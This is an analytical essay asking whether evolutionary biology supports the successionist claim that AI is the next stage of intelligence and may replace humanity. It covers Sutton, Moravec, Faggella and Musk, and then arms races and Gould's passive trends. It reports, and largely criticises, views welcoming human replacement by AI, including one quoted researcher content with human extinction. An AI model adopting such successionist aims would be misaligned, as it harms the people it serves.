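# Does evolutionary biology support the idea that intelligence is destined to advance?

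## Who says AI continues evolution, and what does the argument assume?

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should, or may acceptably, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. One of several arguments for it is based on evolution. According to this argument, intelligence has been growing since life began and AI is the next stage of that growth, so humanity should accept the change or even welcome it. Biologists have debated for more than a century whether evolution has any such direction, so much of the argument depends on claims that evidence can support or undermine.

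Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, makes the argument on the largest scale. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he divided the history of the universe into four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets where life could arise, and human engineers are now producing designed entities. For Sutton, the last stage differs from the one before it because designers understand what they make. Plants and animals are replicators, and two parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. He expects the makers of a designed mind to know how it works, and so to be able to change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction does not allow. He said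 "we should be proud that we are giving rise to this great transition".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument in the 1980s but kept it closer to biology. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, starts with Darwinian evolution, which he calls a process of blind chance that "nevertheless makes progress by burying its many mistakes". He says that after some three billion years it produced nervous systems that can learn. He counts learning as a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try out a new behaviour without growing a new body. In his account, language and then machinery for handling information made evolution faster still. He predicts that once machine minds match human ones, culture will "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots" and humanity's descendants will design their own, smarter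 offspring. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a critical 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Moravec describing these machines as "mind children" and as "ourselves in more potent form". In the book, Moravec foresaw the human species "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. On his page for the episode *Martin Rees*, he describes his podcast as exploring "how we should define and create a worthy successor". In September 2025 he held a symposium on the question at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness there to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it, and he asked whether a better torch might exist. He criticized any ethics that would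 "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, posted on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has little left to do. The philosopher Émile P. Torres reproduces the post and the alarm it caused in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces the image to August 2014, when Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that the new post recast this warning as a possible success.

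### Wanting replacement, predicting it, and wanting to be transformed

Musk's post shows how easily readers can mistake a forecast for a wish. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus concluded from it that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, but Musk had only described what would count as success for a bootloader and left open what happens to the bootloader afterwards. He gave a fuller answer two months later in an interview, published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序* (2026). He expects digital intelligence to outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he does not think humans should therefore give way to it, and the future he likes best is one in which friendly AIs look after a flourishing humanity. He also retold his quarrel with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. By Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist"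 for insisting that humans survive alongside machine minds. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) records that Musk had told an interviewer in July 2026 that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, which is also a forecast.

The writer David Shapiro also makes a prediction without endorsing it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters, but denies that they therefore will or should replace people, because "the physical potential for something does not make it inevitable or correct".

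Some people want AI to succeed humanity. Vox defines AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir, "the next step in cosmic evolution", and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. One guest at Faggella's symposium, a researcher at a major AI company, told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But people can want a successor without wishing anyone harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still allows a digital species to replace humanity. Sutton told Patel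 that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

Opponents sometimes count too many people as supporters. The website Extinction Bounties, which collects statements its operators regard as favouring human extinction, includes the biologist Michael Levin because he urged people to work on "what kind of beings deserve to inherit the future". But one possible answer to Levin's question is that humans, or people much like them, deserve to inherit it.

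Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects instead that the word "successionism" is too narrow. According to Torres, it covers only those who would build wholly new minds and let them displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island". It leaves out a group Torres thinks is larger and more influential, who want humans themselves to become something else by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Many in that group strongly dislike AI successionism. Torres nevertheless thinks their plans would also end with humanity displaced, because transformed beings would find ordinary humans useless and expensive to keep, and that people who say they want the two kinds to coexist are deceiving themselves. The objection to the word is sound, but the argument about where these plans lead is weaker, because a prediction about how posthumans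 would behave cannot show what the people who hope for them want. Torres's own example of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this difference. Amodei has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but Torres concedes that he would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out.

People who make the evolutionary argument are also divided between the two camps. Sutton forecasts succession to digital intelligence "or augmented humans". Moravec found the thought of being outclassed by his own mind children disappointing and wanted people to be "full, unfettered players" in what came next. He devoted much of *After Life* to a way of achieving this, in which a robot surgeon reads a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the mind is running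 in a machine and the skull is empty. Faggella's grid of nine boxes, as London Futurists describe it, sorts people by the future they want and the methods they would use to reach it.

### Four claims in one argument

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes, then rejects, the argument that AI is "the next stage in a natural unfolding" and that it would be wrong to hold it back. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton proposes viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and adds, "in which case it should be embraced". Both statements combine four claims that can be true or false independently of each other.

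| Claim | What it asserts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Intelligence has risen across the history of life as a whole | Increases in many separate branches of life, outnumbering or outweighing the decreases | A rise in a few branches while most stay level or decline |
| Necessity | The rise had to happen, or very probably would happen again | Distant branches reaching high intelligence independently | Steps that happened only once and on which everything later depended |
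| Continuation | AI is the next stage of the same process | A mechanism, common to living things and AI, that produced the earlier rise and is still at work | A different mechanism doing the work in AI |
| Acceptance | Replacing humanity with AI is therefore natural, acceptable or good | A moral reason to value the place where the process leads | Showing that the process could lead there and the outcome still be bad |

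The trend claim is the easiest to measure because it concerns what happened, but a trend could be real and still be an accident. The necessity claim is harder to test because there is only one history of life to study, and anyone studying it lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

A resemblance between biology and technology is not enough to show that AI continues evolution. Plotting both on one accelerating curve, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, would not show that one process made both. Sutton and Moravec provide some evidence against their own claim, because each says the decisive thing about AI is its escape from the old mechanism. Sutton says design is taking over from replication, and Moravec says culture is leaving its Darwinian roots behind. They could answer that they mean a wider process, of which Darwinian evolution was only a part, but then facts about Darwinian evolution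 would lend their claim less support.

Fossils could not confirm the acceptance claim, because it moves from what evolution has done to what people ought to do, and that step needs a moral premise. Shapiro calls the jump from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur. Whether a better premise exists is a question for ethics, and biology matters to it only if the premise mentions evolution.

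Hardly anyone's case depends on all four assumptions. Sutton's main argument that succession is coming concerns political disunity and the tendency of the most intelligent agents to gain resources and power, so it would be unaffected by a finding that animal intelligence has no trend. Verdon does assert a trend, but it is a thermodynamic one to which brains are incidental. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as holding that the universe favours futures in which matter has learned to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". The astronomer Martin Rees, on Faggella's podcast, described humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of designed intelligence, but the episode's title makes stepping aside depend on whether the machines are conscious. A contributor to the online discussion *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines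 a future person who, without relying on any theory of evolution, finds an AI so compassionate and intelligent that they choose it as their descendant instead of having children.

One can also accept the biology and reject the conclusion. *Why I am not a successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Intelligence has increased and the takeover involves no cruelty, but the author considers it a different kind of event from apes giving rise to humans, and does not want humanity to meet the same fate as the chimpanzees.

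### The biology the argument borrows

The llama story depends on descent, so some terms from evolutionary biology are useful here. A *lineage* is a line of descent from parents to offspring over many generations. A *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the mammals or the birds. Lineages split, forming a tree in which every living species sits at the tip of a branch. This conflicts with ranking living animals as earlier and later stages. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Faggella writing of a being "above man as man is above rodents". But humans do not descend from rodents. The two groups share an ancestor that lived some 75 to 90 million years ago, and modern rats and humans have been evolving for the same length of time since then.

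*Natural selection* is the process by which heritable traits spread because their bearers leave more offspring. It requires that individuals differ, that parents pass those differences to their offspring, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. The makeup of the population then shifts, without any foresight. Selection favours what works for a population in its present surroundings, which may mean that a trait shrinks or disappears. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, and live surrounded by food that their host has already digested.

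Traits also spread by luck. *Genetic drift* is change in how common a gene variant is, caused by chance in which animals breed and which copies of a gene they pass on. If a population has N animals, each with two copies of every gene, a mutation may produce one copy of a new variant that makes no difference to survival or reproduction. In the simplest model, each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies, so the new variant has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing the others. That chance is 1 in 100 for 50 animals and 1 in 100,000 for 50,000 animals. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations, where it can spread a mildly harmful variant to every member or eliminate a useful one. The spread of a trait is not enough to show that the trait was an advantage.

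The claim that intelligence has risen is ambiguous until someone specifies whose intelligence. If ten species each score 1 on an imaginary scale, and much later nine still score 1 while the tenth scores 11, the maximum has risen from 1 to 11 and the average has doubled from 1 to 2, although nine of the ten lineages have not changed. If ten species all score 5, and then five rise to 7 while the other five fall to 3, the maximum has risen but the average is unchanged, and as many lineages have declined as have advanced. The average can even rise without any lineage changing. If half the species score 1 and half score 3, and a catastrophe wipes out the low scorers, the average rises from 2 to 3.

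Moravec traces the history of life from the first DNA to nervous systems, learning and language by following whichever creatures had gone furthest at each step. Most life did not take this path. Bacteria and their relatives still vastly outnumber animals, so brains would barely raise the average intelligence of individual organisms. An average over mammal species would look quite different. A steep rise in the human lineage therefore cannot prove a successionist's claim about life as a whole.

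### What counts as intelligence

Those examples use an imaginary scale, and the greatest practical difficulty is that no agreed scale exists. Sutton told Patel that he likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". This definition suits both machines and animals, and it does not require language or anything else peculiar to humans. But it provides no unit of measurement. A bat catches moths in the dark and a squirrel finds nuts that it buried months ago, and the definition gives no way to tell which has achieved more. Successionists also disagree about how far apart humans and other animals are in intelligence. Faggella puts humans far above rodents, while Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence,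 with language as a thin layer on top.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes people for having measured intelligence for centuries "with their own yardstick". Comparative psychologists face this problem when they test how animals learn. In one kind of test, they reward one choice until the animal prefers it, then reward the other and measure how quickly the animal switches. The scores depend on eyesight, hands, appetite and nervousness as well as on learning. Gibbons, for example, once seemed less intelligent than other apes because they did badly at pulling in food on a string. Their hands, built for swinging from branches, couldn't pick up strings lying on a flat surface. They did better when the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings in the 1960s.

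Nobody can test an extinct animal's intelligence, so claims about the past rely on anatomy, usually brain size. Raw size is misleading because larger animals tend to have larger brains. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, roughly six times as much as a human's. (Moravec supposed that the largest animal brains might be up to twenty times as big as ours, which is far too high.) Dividing brain mass by body mass favours small animals instead and ranks some shrews above people. Biologists therefore prefer *relative brain size*, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body mass. This removes much of the effect of body size but doesn't measure how the tissue is organised.

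Counting neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, measures the brain's working parts more directly, but the comparison depends on which neurons are counted. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, against about 86 billion in a human brain. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. Its cerebral cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

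Moravec had to make a choice of this kind when he estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match a person. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its million output cells each deliver ten results a second, and each result takes about 100 computer instructions, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec scaled up by what he called "a compromise factor of 10,000" and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. Neuron count alone would have given him 1 trillion, and volume alone 100 trillion.

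Neurons decay, so researchers estimate the volume and outer shape of an extinct animal's brain from the hollow in its fossil skull. The long record of vertebrate intelligence is therefore largely a record of brain volume. Octopuses do well on many learning tests, but they have no bony skull to fossilize, and about two thirds of their neurons are in their arms.

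## What would it mean for evolution to make progress?

Even a perfect measure of intelligence could only show that intelligence had increased. When Moravec says that evolution "makes progress", he also implies that the change was for the better. In 1988 the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala defined progress as systematic change in a feature along a sequence, in which later members show an improvement in that feature. The direction of change is a matter of description, but judging the later state to be better requires someone to choose a standard. Ayala therefore advised biologists to study direction and leave improvement aside. The philosopher Elliott Sober reduced the same analysis to a formula, which Hugh Desmond quotes in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*: "progress = directional change + values".

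Things often change in one direction without anyone considering the change an improvement, or calling it progress. For example, the Earth's day has been getting longer for billions of years because the tides slow the planet's rotation.

Ayala also asked how steady the improvement is and how widely it applies. Progress might be uniform, with every step an improvement, or it might be a net gain with setbacks. It might be general, covering all of life, or particular to some lineages. CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, a summary of his view from a research centre on human origins, accepts that some lineages have made net progress by many criteria. One of the most meaningful, in this account, is the ability to obtain and process information about the environment, which humans do best. Bacteria rank above humans by another criterion, the ability to synthesize all of one's own components, because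 humans have to get many of theirs by eating other organisms.

Groups of organisms can rank in a completely different order depending on how progress is measured. Among bacteria, plants, insects and mammals, bacteria have persisted longest, for more than three billion years. Plants have the most biomass, the total weight of living matter, and by the estimate Desmond cites they outweigh all animals about 200 times. Insects have the most named species, about a million, against fewer than 7,000 for mammals. Mammals rank first in information processing, mainly because of humans. If the measure is persistence, even an extinct group can rank ahead of a living one. Trilobites, armoured sea animals distantly related to insects, lasted nearly 300 million years. In *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell (2020) calculate that this is about 140 million years longer than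 placental mammals have existed so far.

Someone may have good reasons to measure progress by information processing rather than biomass, but those reasons will be about what is worth having. Even by that measure, progress has not been general. Barnacles and tapeworms are very successful animals, yet Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell think they almost certainly have simpler brains than their ancestors did.

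### The inner drive and what replaced it

Aristotle arranged living things on a scale of perfection, and for about two thousand years his successors assumed that nothing on it moved. In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that lineages climb it through a natural tendency toward greater complexity. If every lineage climbs, no simple organisms should be left, so Lamarck argued that new ones keep arising from non-living matter and that today's microbes began their climb recently. In the 1850s the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that everything, from stars to societies, progresses from the uniform to the differentiated under a single law. Sutton's sequence from dust to designed entities is about as broad.

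Charles Darwin's theory didn't need an upward tendency, but he sometimes wrote as if there were one. He concluded in *On the Origin of Species* that because natural selection works for the good of each being, "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to ...". The economist Amartya Sen warned in his London Review of Books essay *On the Darwinian View of Progress* that some parts of Darwin's thinking about progress are so deep that readers may overlook how doubtful other parts are.

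Many late nineteenth-century biologists doubted that selection was powerful enough to shape evolution. Some turned to *orthogenesis*, the hypothesis that an internal drive carries organisms in a definite direction, in many versions toward a goal. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularized it. The botanist Carl Nägeli had already written of an "inner perfecting principle", while other supporters expected to find an ordinary physical cause. Fossil horses seemed to support the hypothesis, because palaeontologists had assembled a series that ran from small animals with several toes to large ones with a single hoof. Some supporters thought the drive could even carry a species to extinction, and pointed to the enormous antlers of the Irish elk.

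Genetics removed the reason to believe in such a drive. Mutations arise without regard to what an animal needs, and selection can't favor a variant because it will be useful later. An internal drive would have to work through mutation, which is usually too weak to overcome selection. Suppose that in every generation mutation turns 1 in 100,000 copies of a gene into a certain variant, and that animals carrying the variant leave 1 percent fewer offspring. In a large population, the variant becomes more common only until selection removes copies as fast as mutation supplies them. Its frequency is then the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage, or 0.00001 / 0.01, which is 1 copy in 1,000. If the variant were useful, selection would spread it without an internal drive. Long straight trends do occur, but selection can produce them by favoring change in the same direction for a long time. Biologists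 have since found that some mutations arise more often than others and that this affects which adaptations appear, but this bias doesn't direct evolution toward a goal.

Julian Huxley, one of the biologists who combined genetics with natural selection in the 1930s and 1940s, rejected the idea that an inner drive guides evolution but still thought evolution made progress. He defined progress as increasing control over the environment and independence from it, and believed that only the human lineage could still go further. Selection could produce these changes, at least in some lineages. But Huxley chose a standard by which humans do very well, and Ayala's point about values applies to it.

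By the late twentieth century, the idea of progress had almost disappeared from the professional journals, and the philosopher Michael Ruse wanted to know whether biologists had stopped believing in it. In Times Higher Education, he described reading the papers of the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who had ridiculed orthogenesis as a "mysterious inner force" but ardently believed in progress. Simpson wanted grants and professorships for his insecure field. According to Ruse, he wrote one set of books for graduate students with no hint of progress, and a nearly identical set for general readers with a couple of chapters about progress added at the end.

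Ruse told the longer history in his book *Monad to Man* (1996). David Reich, reviewing it in The Wilson Quarterly, traces the habit of leaving progress out of professional papers while endorsing it elsewhere to Darwin's ally T. H. Huxley, Julian's grandfather. Reich thought Ruse had asserted, without really proving, that the geneticist Ronald Fisher's enthusiasm for improving humanity by breeding distorted his science. He found Ruse more convincing on living biologists such as Edward O. Wilson, whose hopes for cultural progress had led him to believe in biological progress. Wilson wrote in 1992 that animals as a whole had evolved upward in brain and behavioural complexity, and called this "what we know in our hearts to be true". If Ruse is right, the absence of progress from the journals is weak evidence against it, because that absence was partly a matter of professional caution. The belief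 of eminent biologists in progress is also weak evidence, since many of them got the idea from somewhere other than their data.

Some still defend the old ranking openly. Ekstig (2014), in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, argues that natural selection raises the upper limit of complexity step by step, so the latest species to emerge is the most complex, and that this species is ours. But *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and several hundred species of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria seem to have evolved within about the last 15,000 years. Ekstig says that humans are the last species when evolution is "seen at large", which seems to exclude more recent species such as these cichlids.

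### Arms races

The more serious defenders of progress accept that evolution has no goal and look for something in natural selection that could keep driving change in one direction. Desmond quotes the biologist George C. Williams, who in 1966 found nothing in the basic structure of the theory to suggest cumulative progress. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation was that selection fits organisms to local conditions, which change more or less at random over geological time as seas advance and retreat and the climate cools and warms. A woolly mammoth was better suited to the cold than a modern elephant is, but it was not better overall.

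The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks Gould left out the most important part of the environment, other living things. He defines progress as the cumulative improvement of a lineage's adaptations to its own way of life. A tapeworm lineage that becomes better adapted to life as a parasite is making progress by this definition, and humans have no special place in it. Dawkins relies on a mechanism that he and John Krebs called an arms race in *Arms races between and within species* (1979).

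Suppose foxes hunt rabbits, and both vary in speed for partly genetic reasons. Faster foxes catch more food and raise more cubs, so over many generations foxes get faster. Rabbits that used to escape are now too slow. The fastest rabbits leave the most young, so the rabbit population speeds up as well. Slower foxes then begin to go hungry, and the cycle starts again. Unlike the weather, foxes tend to change in whatever ways rabbits are worst at coping with. Dawkins uses this process to explain how evolution can move steadily in one direction without foresight.

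Predator and prey need not be under equally strong selection. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life and all its future offspring, whereas a fox that loses only misses its dinner. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, and suggest that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weaker selection.

An arms race can go on for a long time without making either side any safer. In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen studied how long genera and families had survived in many groups of organisms. He found that within a group, the risk of extinction was roughly the same however long a lineage had already lasted. If 10 percent of genera die out every million years, about 349 of an original 1,000 are left after ten million years. Each of those still has a 10 percent chance of dying out in the next million years, although it has had ten million years to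 improve. Van Valen proposed that this was because competitors, predators and parasites had been improving too. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country one must run as fast as possible just to stay in the same place. The constancy is only approximate, and in some groups young genera die out more often than old ones, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that lineages steadily become better at surviving.

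It is less of a problem for Dawkins, because he defines progress by an animal's equipment, not its safety. If foxes go from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour while rabbits go from 42 to 52, the rabbits are still 2 kilometres an hour faster and may be caught about as often as before. But both have better legs, and a modern fox set loose among ancestral rabbits would catch them easily.

Microbiologists can stage that contest in the lab. Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey grew a bacterium together with a virus that attacks it for about 400 bacterial generations, froze samples along the way, and then tested bacteria from one time against viruses from another. The bacteria had come to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses could infect a wider range of bacteria, which is the cumulative improvement that Dawkins describes. But in 2011, Alex Hall and colleagues reported that the escalation slowed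 when the same kind of contest ran for longer. Selection increasingly favoured different defences at different times, probably because resisting every virus had come to do the bacteria more harm than good. An arms race can therefore produce progress in Dawkins's sense for a while, but that progress won't necessarily continue.

Desmond thinks Dawkins's version fails for the reason Gould gave: the winners are better only relative to an environment, and environments change. He bases his own defence of progress on that change. Conditions vary from place to place and season to season, and any variation that no organism yet exploits is an opportunity to escape competitors. Migratory birds, for example, can live on seasonal gluts of food that resident birds cannot use up. Living things also create opportunities for each other, as when plants evolved to stay in place and became food for grazing animals.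 Desmond concludes that life as a whole should come to exploit more and more of the variation around it.

This trend resembles the one successionists need, since detecting and responding to variation is a large part of what brains do. But it does not put living things in a single order. Desmond ranks octopuses and their relatives above clams, because they can sense and respond to much more, but sees no way to rank a deep-sea anglerfish against a mole. The trend also doesn't require simpler ways of life to disappear. Sloths, which live by saving energy, make up a quarter of the weight of mammals in some jungles. Desmond derives the trend for idealized conditions and leaves testing it against fossils to others.

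In the newest defence of evolutionary progress, *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, Silvia De Cesare (2026) argues that living beings have a kind of value of their own, by which adaptation to local conditions can count as improvement. She too is cautious about life as a whole, and only tentatively proposes *evolvability* as the standard. This is a lineage's capacity to produce useful new variation, and bacteria may have plenty of it.

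### When would an arms race favour intelligence?

An evolutionary arms race doesn't have to favor intelligence. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries tetrodotoxin, a poison also found in pufferfish, and a single newt can contain enough to kill a person. Some garter snakes can eat the newts because mutations have altered the proteins in their nerves and muscles that the poison would normally block. In places, the newts have become extremely poisonous and the snakes extremely resistant without either having to become more intelligent.

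Other contests do reward better processing of information, though often of a very narrow kind. Dawkins and Krebs use cuckoos and similar birds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, as their example of a race between species. Hosts that can spot a strange egg throw it out, which favours cuckoos whose eggs are harder to tell from the host's own. The hosts get better at recognizing eggs, but this is no reason to expect them to get better at anything else.

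An arms race favours general intelligence only if a slightly larger brain leads to more surviving offspring than putting the same resources into muscle, shell or poison would. Armour works the first time and even while the animal is asleep, whereas an animal that learns from experience must survive its first encounters with a danger. Learning is most useful when dangers vary within a lifetime. Desmond describes a simpler case in bryozoans, tiny colonial water animals that grow defences when predators are about. The defences are worth growing only if the number of predators changes within the bryozoans' lifespan, but more slowly than they can react. Much the same should be true of learning. An inherited reflex takes fewer resources against a threat that never changes, and a threat that changes every minute will be different again before the animal has learned anything. Desmond notes that if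 stable environments became more common, selection would turn against the ability to process information.

Predators and prey might meet these conditions, and palaeontologists have looked for signs of this in fossil skulls. Rivals of the same species seem a more promising case, because an opponent who can learn and plan can change tactics within a lifetime. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that this happened to human ancestors. As they gained control over natural dangers, he argued, competition with each other mattered more, and it took place between coalitions based on kinship and the exchange of favours. Anyone better at predicting and outmanoeuvring rivals had an advantage, but their descendants had to compete with rivals who had inherited the same skill, so the standard kept rising.

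*Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* uses this proposal to explain why human ancestors, "and them alone", diverged so far from their closest relatives. Chimpanzees also compete in coalitions, so coalitions cannot have been enough. Alexander added mastery of the environment as a further condition, and *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* (2022) adds an increase in cooperation that may have allowed the runaway process to start. Each special condition the explanation needs helps account for why only one lineage went this way, but also leaves less reason to expect the same of others.

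## Can complexity rise without any tendency to rise?

An arms race can push a lineage in one direction for a while, but the complexity of the most complex organism alive could have risen over time even if nothing had pushed any lineage toward greater complexity. *Complexity* here means how many different kinds of parts an organism has, how many interactions there are between them, or how many levels of parts within parts it has, whether or not they are useful. Complexity is different from intelligence, but the argument applies to any trait with a lowest possible value, including intelligence.

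Gould explained the argument in his book *Full House* (1996) with an old teaching example from probability theory. A drunk man leaves a bar and staggers about on a pavement thirty feet wide, between the bar's wall and a gutter. Each stagger carries him five feet and is as likely to take him toward the wall as toward the gutter. If he hits the wall, he stays there until a stagger takes him the other way. If he reaches the gutter, he falls in and stays there. Starting from the wall, he has only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the gutter in six staggers, but he always gets there eventually, after 42 staggers on average. He has no preference for the gutter, but he ends up in it because the wall is the only thing that blocks his way.

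The idea of a lower limit came into this debate through body size. According to Cope's rule, groups of animals tend to get larger over geological time. Biologists usually attributed this to the advantages of being large, such as catching more prey or keeping warm more easily. In 1973 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley pointed out that new groups tend to start small. If the founders are close to the smallest size at which they can survive, their descendants have much more room to grow than to shrink, so the average rises as they spread out. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, considers this the best explanation for the rise in average body size among mammals as a whole. The most common mammal size has stayed small throughout their history and is now about 100 grams. He adds that a second cluster of species at around 30 kilograms may reflect a real optimum for some groups,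 a pattern that spreading from a lower limit would not explain.

In *Trends as changes in variance* (1988), Gould found the same pattern in planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells. They diversified three times, the second and third times after a mass extinction, and each time the largest species became larger. The founders were small each time, small species never disappeared, and the most common size changed little, though textbooks counted these as three cases of Cope's rule. The lower size limit came from how researchers collect the shells, not from biology. They wash sediment through sieves and lose anything smaller than the finest mesh, 150 micrometres.

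Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), extended the argument to all of life. He thought chemistry and physics forced life to begin about as simple as a living thing can be, at what he called the "left wall" of complexity. Every so often, a lineage became more complex than any organism before it. Many other lineages became simpler, but they set no records because simple organisms were already abundant. Bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are. Presenting the successive record-holders for complexity (jellyfish, trilobites, fish, dinosaurs, humans) as a single progression joins separate branches of life, since no trilobite was the ancestor of any fish. Moravec's history of life does the same. *Scaling life's right wall*, the Irish Times' review of the book, quotes Gould's conclusion: "The vaunted progress of life is really random motion away from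 simple beginnings".

### Sixteen lineages and a coin

A small model shows how this works. Sixteen lineages start at level 0, the lowest level. At each step, every lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except at level 0, where it is equally likely to move up or stay. The table gives the expected number of lineages at each level.

| Steps taken | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean level |
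|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

After four steps the mean has risen to 1.19 and the maximum to 4, although the coin is fair and the most common level is still the floor. Sixteen lineages make 64 tosses in four steps, and on average 32 of these are downward. But 19 of those 32 have no effect because the lineage is already on the floor. These 19 blocked falls account for the entire rise in the mean, since 19 divided by 16 is 1.19.

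The maximum doesn't depend on the floor. If lineages can fall below 0, the same coin flips leave 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 lineages at levels −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The mean stays at 0, but the maximum is still 4. A new record therefore requires only that lineages vary and that there are enough of them.

Suppose the coin is weighted so that each lineage has a 75 percent chance of going up at each step. With the floor back in place, the mean after four steps is 2.40, only 11 percent of lineages are on the floor, and the most common level is 2. The maximum is still 4, so someone who knew only the highest level reached at each step could not tell whether the coin was fair or weighted.

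The biologist Daniel McShea called the two cases driven and passive trends, which are now their usual names. In a *driven trend*, increases outnumber or outweigh decreases within lineages at every level of complexity. In a *passive trend*, lineages have no such bias, and the mean rises because a limit blocks change in one direction. McShea's *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996) illustrates both with a computer model. Each group begins as a single lineage, and at every step each lineage may become more or less complex, split in two or die out. He ran the model with strong, weak and no bias, and with and without limits. The maximum complexity rose in every version except the one with a ceiling.

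A trend can be passive even if natural selection caused every change in it. Confusion over the word "passive" underlies the objection in *The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* that Gould makes complexity something organisms merely wander into, when it ought to be a product of natural selection. Selection could have favoured every step in the model, up or down. One crustacean may feed better with an extra kind of limb, while a relative that lives as a parasite does better with fewer. If such cases balance out across many lineages, the trend is passive. Selection can also maintain the lower limit on complexity by killing anything too simple to survive.

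Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, would prefer to drop McShea's terms because they imply that a force acts in one case but not in the other, when the real difference is whether changes are consistently biased. Randomness in such models often reflects what researchers don't know. Mix recounts that the palaeontologist David Raup, who compared fossil trends with random walks in the 1970s, called the process "pseudorandom". Every extinction has causes, but someone studying thousands of extinctions may be unable to trace the causes or may choose to ignore them.

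### Three ways to tell them apart

The simplest test is to track the minimum complexity in a group. If that minimum rises while the group is diversifying, the trend is probably driven, because the whole range is moving up. In the simulations shown in *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject for teachers and students, the minimum rises in the driven case and stays near the lower limit in the passive one.

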